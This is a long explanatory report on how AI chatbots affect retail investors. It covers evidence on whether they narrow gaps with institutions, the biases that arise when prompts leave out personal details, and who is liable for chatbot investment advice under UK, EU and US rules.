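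A single outage also matters less when other AI tools are available. Qiang Cheng told Lee that big institutions usually have several, so the failure of one shouldn't stop them. Retail investors can switch too, by opening Claude or Gemini in a browser. Switching is less convenient for those who have linked their accounts to ChatGPT, because the replacement won't have their holdings unless they type them in.

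Failures are also often partial. On 11 May 2026, ChatGPT users had trouble uploading files, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* This would have hindered an investor trying to upload a company's annual report, but one asking why its share price had fallen might not have noticed. Researchers who count only full outages would miss the event, but counting every reported fault would include many investors who were unaffected.

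## Who gains from cheap financial knowledge?

Investors can get free answers from ChatGPT, or from Gemini if ChatGPT is unavailable, and this is the basis for the popular claim that chatbots democratise finance. The claim combines four predictions, some of which could be right and others wrong: more people will get advice, retail investors will understand company news better, their disadvantage against institutions will shrink, and those who know least will gain most.

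### Do more people get advice?

Human advice is expensive for people with small savings, and advisers earn little from giving it to them. An investor with $20,000 pays $200 a year at a 1% fee. An adviser who spends ten hours getting to know this client and writing a plan earns $20 an hour in the first year, before office costs. The same ten hours for a client with $1 million bring in $10,000, so advisers have good reason to prefer wealthy clients. In the UK, only about 9% of adults took regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, according to the FCA, though many of the others had nothing to invest or didn't want help.

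People can get financial advice from a chatbot for free. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, far more than human advisers could serve. In the experiment in *The Double-Edged Mind*, access to a chatbot also led more participants to invest in the stock market.

Some evidence from real markets suggests that AI brings in newcomers. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* reports a field experiment in China on online calls in which investors question a company's managers. When a company's disclosures came with AI-written summaries, less experienced investors asked a larger share of the questions, and managers gave longer and more detailed answers.

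The evidence supports this part of the claim if "advice" includes explanations, which make up most of what investors ask for. It's less clear how many of these people had no other source of advice. HSBC found heavy use of AI among people with at least $100,000 to invest, who are the clients human advisers most want.

### Do retail investors understand company news better?

The managers of most large companies hold a quarterly earnings call to discuss results and answer analysts' questions. Anyone can listen, but a call often lasts 40 minutes to an hour, and the transcript averages about 7,000 words. For years, institutions have had software to analyse these transcripts.

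To measure AI sentiment, Anne Chang, Xiumin Martin and colleagues had ChatGPT score 19 years of these calls by how positive they were, WashU Olin reports. After ChatGPT's release, retail investors' trades began to match the scores, while short sellers' trades began to match them less closely, according to Renmin Business School's *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025). The researchers treat short sellers as sophisticated institutions, so they take this as a sign that inequality between the two groups fell.

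Trading on ChatGPT's scores helps investors only if the scores predict returns. Positive scores did predict higher returns, about equally well before and after the release, and prices did not reverse later. This counts against He's view that retail investors push prices too far when many of them follow ChatGPT. ChatGPT's training data may have included what happened after some of the older calls, which would make its scores look better than they were, but the similar results after the release make this less of a concern.

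Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh approached the question through companies' written disclosures. They scored companies by how well an AI system could turn their filings into something useful for a non-expert. The score tends to be high for companies with detailed, complex filings, where a chatbot has most to add. After ChatGPT's release, trading by better-informed investors fell in the shares of high-scoring companies, and so did trading costs, according to UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*. The researchers take this as a sign that experts lost some of their advantage in interpreting public documents. (An AI wrote the school's account and a staff member edited it, so its details deserve a little caution.)

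This can be consistent with the outage studies, in which informed trading seemed to fall when ChatGPT was unavailable. ChatGPT's users lose an advantage over everyone else during an outage, but that advantage shrinks over several years as more people use ChatGPT. But companies with complex filings differ from others in many ways, so something other than ChatGPT may have changed how people traded their shares.

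Retail orders for the high-scoring companies also became more one-sided, which suggests that investors were drawing similar conclusions from the same documents. AI affected trading more for good news than for bad. People seem to react to bad news without stopping to ask a chatbot what it means.

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of comparing different companies. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a 2024 study in which Alex Kim and colleagues randomly gave participants either anonymous earnings call transcripts or GPT-4o's summaries of them. One version of the summaries was for people with little financial knowledge, and another was for people with college-level knowledge and investing experience. Participants predicted whether each company's earnings would rise the next year and divided a hypothetical $1,000 between two similar companies and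 cash.

Both novices and experienced participants forecast better with a summary written for their level than with a raw transcript. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by MIT News and apparently about the same research, investors with the summaries also earned higher returns. The calls dated from 2010 to 2022, though, so GPT-4o may have recognised some companies and included hints of what happened next in its summaries.

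Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that chatbots help retail investors interpret company news. They don't establish that this makes investors richer, because the experiment left out trading costs and people who understand earnings calls better may trade more.

### Does the gap with institutions shrink?

About half of the investors in Blankespoor and colleagues' survey expected AI to level the playing field between professionals and amateurs. Among those who had never used AI for investing, 39% expected this.

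Evidence from hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people, points the other way. Sheng and colleagues studied 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to September 2024. They couldn't observe directly which ones used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from the shares each company reported holding:

1. ChatGPT read companies' earnings calls and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether revenue would rise, on a scale from −1 to 1.
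2. For each hedge fund company and quarter, the researchers calculated how much of the change in its holdings they could explain with five ordinary facts about the shares, such as recent returns.
3. They added ChatGPT's 14 answers and calculated how much more they could explain. They called this increase the fund company's reliance on AI.

A stricter statistical test suggested that 21% of hedge fund companies had adopted generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and close to 60% in 2024. A survey of 45 hedge funds showed a similar trend.

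After mid-2022, heavier reliance was associated with risk-adjusted returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher. This figure compares a fund company three quarters of the way up the range of reliance with one a quarter of the way up, although the paper's abstract presents it as the advantage of adopters over non-adopters.

Other investment companies, such as mutual fund managers, also increased their use of AI, but without a clear benefit. Their raw returns fell as their reliance on it rose, while one measure of risk-adjusted return improved slightly. Among hedge fund companies, the larger, older and more active ones gained. The gains were largest at companies that had advertised jobs for AI specialists before ChatGPT's release, where a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance went with an extra 1.32% return per quarter, compared with 0.25% for hedge fund companies in general.

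The size of these gains is uncertain. The researchers calculated returns from end-of-quarter holdings, which leaves out short positions, trades within the quarter and the fees that clients pay. Their measure of reliance can also be inflated by chance. Adding 14 columns of random numbers to step 3 would increase the proportion of a fund's trades that appears to be explained, especially if the fund held few stocks. For a fund with 55 stocks, the increase would average about 0.26 (14 ÷ 54), which is also the average reliance in the study. High reliance may therefore partly reflect a concentrated portfolio, and the main tests don't control for the number of stocks held.

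The test for adoption does correct for this, and luck can't explain why so many funds began to pass it in 2022, so hedge funds almost certainly started using AI in their trading. It is less certain that AI earned them 2 to 4 percentage points a year.

### How equal access produces unequal results

Suppose an individual and a hedge fund use the same model at the same price. The individual pastes in one earnings call and asks whether the results were good. The fund uses a program to ask the model 14 questions about each of 4,000 companies every quarter. It gets 56,000 answers and trades only where they are most extreme. Even if the model is equally accurate for both, the fund can choose from far more opportunities.

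An individual can get the same answer from the model as the fund, but the fund can also combine it with data it has bought. Its specialists may notice when the model has misread an earnings call, and its program can place an order before the individual has finished reading the reply. Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds gained from ChatGPT's readings of individual companies but little from its readings of the wider economy. This fits that account, since automation saves the most work when thousands of companies have to be analysed separately.

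The advantage may not last. In 2022, shares that AI-reliant hedge funds traded heavily had wider bid-ask spreads, a sign that dealers feared trading against someone better informed. The effect was seven times as large on days when companies announced earnings. By 2024, when most hedge funds had adopted AI, there was no significant increase in spreads on those days. But this may only mean hedge funds had caught up with one another.

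People who never use AI may benefit from those who do. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which only some investors can afford sophisticated analysis. Their trades move the price, so other investors can learn some of that analysis from it. In a simulation, wider use of AI made prices more informative for investors with limited abilities and less informative for advanced ones. It also cut the benefit of upgrading to better analysis by 44%. Real investors may behave differently from simulated ones, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would help an investor who simply buys at the market price.

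None of these studies compares the profits of retail investors and hedge funds in the same market. Before costs, investors as a group earn the market's return, so any extra return hedge funds earn must come from other investors, who could as easily be mutual funds as individuals. People who buy and hold an index fund mostly avoid competing for these extra returns, which is another reason to prefer index funds.

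Retail investors have probably narrowed the gap with institutions in reading earnings calls. The evidence doesn't show that their overall disadvantage has shrunk, and if the hedge fund results are even roughly right, the best-equipped institutions have increased their lead.

### AI on investment forums

Retail investors also come across AI-written analysis that other people post online. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares Seeking Alpha with the Reddit forum WallStreetBets from June 2022 to December 2024. Seeking Alpha pays its authors, makes them disclose any shares they hold in the companies they cover, and has more than 60 editors who review articles before publication. WallStreetBets has no such review.

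The researchers used a commercial detector to estimate the probability that AI had written each item. On Seeking Alpha, the average probability rose from nearly zero to 13.7% in late 2023, then fell after the site began discouraging AI-written articles. On WallStreetBets, the average reached 7.1% by the end of 2024.

| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| When authors used AI more | When covering a company for the first time in six months (22% more likely) | After heavy retail buying (44–55% higher) |
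| Readers' comments after AI-written items | 10% less spread in opinion | Tended to take on the mood of the post |
| Share prices after AI-written items | Rose about 0.35% in a week after very positive articles, with no later reversal | 44% higher odds of a lottery-like jump in the next week |

Authors on Seeking Alpha seem to have used AI to research companies they didn't know well, while those on WallStreetBets seem to have used it to write more persuasively about shares people were already excited about. The tone of Seeking Alpha articles produced without AI did not predict returns.

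The study can't show whether the editors' moderation caused the difference, because the two sites differ in their readers, their rules and whether they pay authors. The researchers also didn't assign AI to authors at random, and an author who bothers to research an unfamiliar company may write a better article with or without it.

The comparison slightly weakens the case that language models democratise financial knowledge, because the AI-written content that looked useful was mostly reaching people who were already well off. Seeking Alpha, where that content appeared, charges for subscriptions, while WallStreetBets is free to read. By Seeking Alpha's own figures, its average retail user has a household income of $321,000 and $1.5 million to invest.

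### Do the least knowledgeable gain most?

In the experiment with earnings calls, they gained least. Summaries at the reader's own level improved forecasts by 18% for experienced participants and 7% for novices. Everyone improved and the gap still widened, as these invented accuracy scores show:

| | Raw transcript | AI summary | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60 | 70.8 | 18% |
| Novice | 50 | 53.5 | 7% |
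| Gap | 10 | 17.3 | |

The two groups read different summaries, which may explain part of the gap between the groups. The novices' version was simpler and may have left out details that would have helped them forecast.

Other evidence suggests that people who start from a worse position gain more. In Baldinger's study, investors with poorly diversified portfolios got more than twice the average benefit from the assistant, and Ross and colleagues found that less sophisticated people were easier to talk out of misconceptions.

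Research outside finance suggests why the results differ. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews studies of AI at work and in education, and finds that AI narrowed gaps when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or worked on tasks it did reliably well. For example, when customer support agents got an assistant trained on their most successful colleagues' conversations, novices' productivity rose most. AI widened gaps or did harm when users had to judge its output themselves. Kenyan entrepreneurs, for instance, had to decide which parts of an AI's open-ended business advice to follow.

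Some investment advice, such as "Buy a cheap fund that holds the whole market", can be followed without understanding much finance, and people with badly chosen portfolios have the most to gain from it. A summary of an earnings call takes more skill to use, because the reader still has to judge whether the news is already in the share price and whether the model has missed something. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's earnings forecasts were significantly less accurate than analysts' forecasts. An experienced investor might think to check the model's forecast against the analysts'.

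The people who could gain most from simple advice are less likely to ask for it. In Blankespoor and colleagues' survey, investors who had taken more finance and accounting courses were more likely to use generative AI and used it more often. The difference in adoption remained after the researchers accounted for how often people consulted companies' financial information, so novices' lack of interest in research doesn't fully explain it. The gap may persist, because less sophisticated investors were also less likely to plan to use AI in future.

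Age has a less consistent effect. Older investors were less likely to have tried AI, but those who had used it as often as younger users. After accounting for current use and other factors, younger investors were less likely to plan to use it in future. The researchers suggest that inexperience makes it harder for younger investors to find valuable uses.

There is little evidence on whether the use of AI for investing rises with income. HSBC's 73% for wealthy investors is higher than in most polls of investors in general, but the surveys asked different questions in different countries. Richer people might be expected to use AI more for investing, since they have more to invest.

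### Why an unclear question gets poorer advice

Among people who do ask, some get more useful answers than others. HEC Paris reports that less engaged users of the Chinese platform tended to ask broad, loosely structured questions about a company or the market. More engaged users, and those who mentioned financial measures, asked the chatbot to analyse accounts, compare companies and explain causes.

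When a question leaves out details about the investor, the model guesses them, and its guesses suit some investors better than others. *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, by Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues, compared how 1,272 people and 1,350 AI-generated respondents rated shares, bonds and cash. By default, the models' ratings leaned toward the preferences of young people with high incomes, but this bias disappeared when the prompts included demographic details.

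Suppose two people each ask a language model where to invest $20,000, give no other details, and are told to hold 60% in shares. This is about right for a well-paid young engineer with a risk aversion of 2.6. For a cleaner close to retirement with a risk aversion of 6, the best allocation to shares is 26% under the earlier assumptions, and following the model's advice is about as harmful as paying a fee of $230 a year. Leaving out personal details harms the cleaner more because the model's default answer is further from what the cleaner needs.

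People need some financial knowledge to judge which details to include in a prompt. Someone who has never heard of risk tolerance is unlikely to mention theirs, or to explain that they may need the money next year. In the lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, prompts from people with gaps in their financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that the least knowledgeable investors gain the most. They can gain a lot from simple advice to diversify, if they ask for it and follow it, but they tend to gain less from tools that require users to ask good questions and read the answers critically.

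Chatbots could reduce this disadvantage by asking for the missing facts before they answer. Access to users' bank accounts should help too, but bank records don't show when a person hopes to retire or how they would feel after losing a third of their savings.

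## Who answers for bad advice

A human adviser must ask when a client will need the money, and one who doesn't may have to compensate the client for the resulting loss. This rule may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because in the FCA's view its answers may not count as regulated advice.

### Where information becomes advice

A UK firm needs authorisation to make a personal recommendation, such as "You should sell your government bonds and buy this index fund." Guidance narrows the options without recommending anything to a particular person, as in "People who need their money within five years usually keep it out of shares." A statement such as "Shares have beaten bonds over most long periods" is information.

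The legal tests differ between countries:

| | What makes it regulated | Standard the firm must meet |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Advice on a particular investment, given by way of business; for most authorised firms, only a personal recommendation counts | Suitability and the client's best interests |
| EU | A personal recommendation about specific financial instruments | Suitability and the client's best interests |
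| US investment adviser | Advice about securities, given as a business and for compensation | Fiduciary duty, which combines care and loyalty |
| US broker | A recommendation of a securities trade or strategy to a retail customer | The customer's best interest |

The EU test comes from MiFID II, a 2014 directive that the UK's rules still resemble. In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers advisers, and Regulation Best Interest has covered brokers since 2020.

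The duties that follow are similar everywhere. The firm must learn enough about the client to judge whether a recommendation fits, avoid putting its own interests first, manage or disclose conflicts of interest, and keep records for at least five years. Records matter more with chatbots than they did with human advisers. When Mezzi rewrote its assistant's hidden instructions, customers' purchases changed within weeks, and even a customer who had saved every conversation would not have known why.

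The UK test for regulated advice is wider for unauthorised companies than for authorised firms such as banks. An unauthorised company's advice on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as regulated advice even when it isn't tailored to anyone. General advice such as "hold more in shares" doesn't count in either case. GPT-5.2's typical answers named types of investment, so they would often fall outside the test. A list of ticker symbols with reasons to buy them seems much closer to meeting it.

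The FCA nevertheless treats general-purpose chatbots as unregulated. It explains in the notes to its survey of young investors that these tools respond to all sorts of prompts and "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". This makes a tool's regulatory status depend on its purpose rather than on what it tells the user. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this conclusion in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), for which his team asked several widely available models for specific financial advice.

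It is reasonable to draw the line according to a tool's purpose, since almost any software that produces text can be made to discuss shares. But that test will be difficult to apply to products like ChatGPT's linked accounts in the US, which OpenAI launched as "a new personal finance experience" and which can read a user's investments.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, also finds that AI puts pressure on the rules about who needs authorisation. It describes five stages of delegation, from using AI as a tool to letting it act alone while a person monitors it. The pressure comes at the third stage, when AI recommends and a person decides, and many investors already use chatbots this way.

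In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes publishers of genuine publications from its definition of an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters offering impersonal advice. A chatbot that answers general questions resembles such a newsletter in some ways, but the resemblance is much weaker if it has read the user's account balances.

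### One recommendation, three channels

Suppose the investor from the earlier examples lives in the UK, has £20,000, and needs £5,000 of it for a house deposit in March. In December they follow a recommendation to move that £5,000 from government bonds into a named index fund. By March the fund has fallen 30%, and the £5,000 is worth £3,500.

Compensation for unsuitable advice normally aims to put the client where suitable advice would have left them, so the claim would be about £1,500 plus whatever the bonds would have earned. If shares had risen, the client would have no loss to claim for, although the advice would have been just as bad. A regulator who counts complaints will therefore miss a lot of bad advice while markets are rising.

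If the recommendation came straight from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, the investor can't use either of the usual British protections. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints against authorised firms without charging the customer, and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) pays some claims when an authorised firm has failed. Even if Fatchett is right that the chatbot's provider needs authorisation, it doesn't have it, so neither scheme would normally help.

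That leaves the investor with ordinary law. They can't sue the model, which has no legal personality, but could try suing the company behind it. A paying subscriber might argue that the company failed to provide the service with reasonable care and skill, as the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires.

An investor might also sue for negligence. In 1963, the House of Lords accepted in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* that someone can be liable for a careless statement on which another person reasonably relied. The bank being sued still won, because it had disclaimed responsibility. Chatbots usually attach disclaimers to their answers about investments too, though terms in consumer contracts also have to be fair. How a court would apply these rules to a chatbot's stock tip is unsettled. Mills notes that consumer law may provide redress in some cases, but that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of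 England and Wales, thinks the effectiveness of consumer law may need further scrutiny.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, wouldn't help much either. It covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a purely financial loss like this one.

When a bank embeds an assistant in its own service, the bank is responsible for the advice, whichever company built the model. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA holds that firms remain responsible for AI services that third parties supply. The bank must also have a named senior manager who takes "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area.

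The investor can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman, or sue for a breach of the suitability rules. The two sides would probably dispute whether the assistant gave advice at all. If the bank had instructed the assistant to give only information, but it recommended the fund anyway, the bank could hardly use those instructions as a defence. A vaguer answer, such as "many people in your position choose this fund", would be harder to classify as advice or information.

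Even if it makes no personal recommendation, the bank has to meet the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The ombudsman can take a breach of the Duty into account, but the customer can't sue over it directly.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The small-claims decision doesn't bind British courts, but its reasoning would fit a bank's assistant well.

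In the US, the equivalent question is whether a broker's assistant has made a recommendation. Under 2001 guidance from the predecessor of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, a search tool that let customers sort shares by their own criteria generally did not make a recommendation, but a message urging a particular customer to buy a particular share did. Asking Alpha for "stocks at 52-week highs" resembles using the search tool, while an assistant that looks at someone's holdings and names a fund to balance them resembles the message.

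An investor whose human adviser used a chatbot has the strongest claim. The adviser's firm owes the client the full set of duties, even if the idea came from a model. The client may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and doesn't need to know this to prove that the advice was unsuitable.

Most of the unsettled questions are between the businesses. The firm might try to recover the £1,500 from the chatbot's provider, but the provider's terms of service would be an obstacle. It's also unclear how much of the adviser's exchange with the chatbot belongs in the client's file. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, addressed part of this in May 2024, when it told firms that their management remains responsible for decisions involving AI. Its statement covered staff who use tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge.

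So the same advice can come with nearly full protection or almost none, depending on who passed it on. A human adviser doesn't necessarily make the advice better. In the German savings bank experiment, bankers changed many of the AI's recommendations without improving their average quality. But the banker's involvement does reliably give the client somebody to claim against.

### What investors think they are owed

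Many people don't know about this difference. On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some in the next year:

| Belief | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI-generated financial information is regulated | 44% |
| It's fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI's output | 38% |
| The FSCS or the ombudsman would compensate them if AI advice went wrong | 32% |
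| AI can provide inaccurate information | 73% |

The FCA counts the first and third beliefs as mistakes. They are mistakes about general-purpose chatbots, but a respondent thinking of their bank's assistant could be partly right, so the true level of confusion may be somewhat lower. With 666 respondents, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

In April 2026, researchers working for the FCA avoided the ambiguity in a larger survey by asking 5,026 consumers to imagine a specific situation, in which they got investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Only 40% knew that they would have no official way to seek redress, EconoTimes reports. Many of the other 60% were presumably unsure, which is less dangerous than confidently expecting compensation.

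### Warnings and reminders

Regulators have mostly responded by warning investors and reminding firms of existing rules. In January 2024 the SEC (the main US securities regulator), FINRA and the association of state regulators warned people not to rely solely on AI-generated information when investing. ESMA issued a similar warning in March 2025, pointing out that publicly available AI tools are not authorised or supervised and have no obligation to act in the user's best interest.

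FINRA told firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its annual oversight report in December 2025, it suggested steps such as keeping logs of prompts and answers and tracking which version of a model a firm used.

The SEC came closest to a new rule. In July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that steers investors, instead of only disclosing them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

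In October 2026, Jessica Rusu, chief data, information and intelligence officer at the UK's FCA, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The FCA set no deadline. Disclaimers might correct some of the false beliefs in the table, but they don't improve the advice, and under *Hedley Byrne* they may make it harder for a user to claim for bad advice. In the experiments on disclosure, telling people only that they were talking to an AI had no effect.

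### Targeted support

The UK has also made it easier for regulated firms to give customers useful help. Targeted support, which began in April 2026, sits between guidance and full advice. A firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, designs a recommendation that suits the group, checks that a customer belongs to it, and makes the recommendation.

For example, a bank might define a group of customers with more than £10,000 in cash, no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money within five years, and suggest that they consider a diversified fund. The investor with a house deposit to pay in March would not belong to this group, so the bank should not suggest the fund to them. This protection works only if the bank asks about spending plans and the customer answers accurately.

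This is much cheaper than a full review of someone's finances, and could reach many people who never see an adviser. But it is deliberately less personal than what ChatGPT offers anyone who types in their circumstances. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering the same. Mills suggests revisiting the limits if AI becomes more capable and less prone to error, so that firms could use it to give more individual support.

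### Should chatbots have advisers' duties?

The argument for extending the duties is that a general-purpose chatbot can narrow someone's options or recommend a course of action, as the law firm TLT points out in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. This puts its regulated competitors at a disadvantage if only they have obligations, and the chatbot's other uses don't make its users less vulnerable. Mills adds that subscriptions, referral deals and paid placement could establish a business much like regulated advice before the rules cover it. Parliament's Treasury Committee also listed misleading, unregulated advice from AI search engines among the risks to consumers in its January 2026 report, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

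One argument against liability is that providers would refuse to answer. A company that earns little from a free user has good reason to block questions about investing if each answer could lead to a claim. Public's assistant already turned away requests for advice. Some of the people who made them would have asked a social media forum instead of an adviser, and others would have done nothing.

Holding no shares can be expensive. Someone who should hold 39% in shares but holds none is clearly better off following a chatbot that recommends 60% in a broad fund, even though that is too much. If the same chatbot moves someone from 39% to 85%, that person ends up worse off than with no shares at all. Whether strict duties would help therefore depends on how many people of each kind ask for advice, which nobody has measured.

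Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test of what happens when investors lose access to chatbots. Their portfolios became more volatile with no improvement in risk-adjusted returns, which gives opponents of strict rules some support. But the ban blocked every use of ChatGPT, while a provider facing new duties might still explain bond funds and refuse only to name a specific fund.

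The duties can also be introduced separately. A suitability duty requires the provider to find out about the user, and refusing to answer is easier. A ban on secretly steering users toward products that pay the provider requires no knowledge of the user, so it gives the provider no reason to refuse. The check that Greubel and colleagues propose for dominated products would also apply to a chatbot that knows only the amount the client is investing. Starting with loyalty and adding suitability later would address the clearest abuses without making it much harder for people to get answers to ordinary questions.

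The Designated Activities Regime, an existing part of British law, could be used for this. It lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules even if the company carrying it out is not otherwise regulated, as Slaughter and May explains in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

For now the FCA prefers to wait. Mills recommended reviewing general-purpose models outside the FCA's remit within three to six months of July 2026. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or change nothing. In October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, had also warned against premature regulation, although it was discussing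 AI agents in general rather than chatbots that give investment advice.

### Checking the advice

Whatever the rules, someone has to find out what chatbots are recommending. Mills proposes that the FCA monitor how much consumers rely on AI, look for evidence of harm, and track changes in how providers make money. The review also recommends that the FCA's AI Lab test models itself instead of relying on companies' assessments, though the lab would not certify the models. Regulated firms would continue testing their systems after launch and have controls to detect when a system behaves outside expected limits.

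EconoTimes reports that the FCA is incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into current work. The FCA has published examples of good and poor practice, which include testing results across customer groups but add no new requirements. Rusu also said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss is easy to recognise when a payment system fails, but much harder when an assistant recommends a risky fund and the market happens to rise.

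Researchers' audits are better suited to that problem because they don't require anyone to lose money first. They also don't require the provider's permission, since an auditor can send prompts like any other user. Examples include the retest audit by Bakshi and colleagues and tests that change only a client's gender.

Such audits need a large enough sample. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a gap of 1.8 percentage points between the equity shares recommended to men and women, and answers to an identical prompt vary with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The difference between two matched answers then has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points (6.5 × √2). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level, the auditor needs about 200 matched pairs, or 400 answers. A program could collect these very quickly, but most consumer tests use only a handful of questions.

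An outside auditor can't see the system prompt, the payments behind a recommendation or what users did next. These are all in the provider's records, which the FCA can demand much more easily from a bank than from an AI company outside its remit. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, the FCA set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

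Audits also go out of date quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models released between late 2025, when work on the review began, and July, when it was published. A provider can change the system prompt even more often, so an audit of last month's chatbot may not describe the one investors use today.
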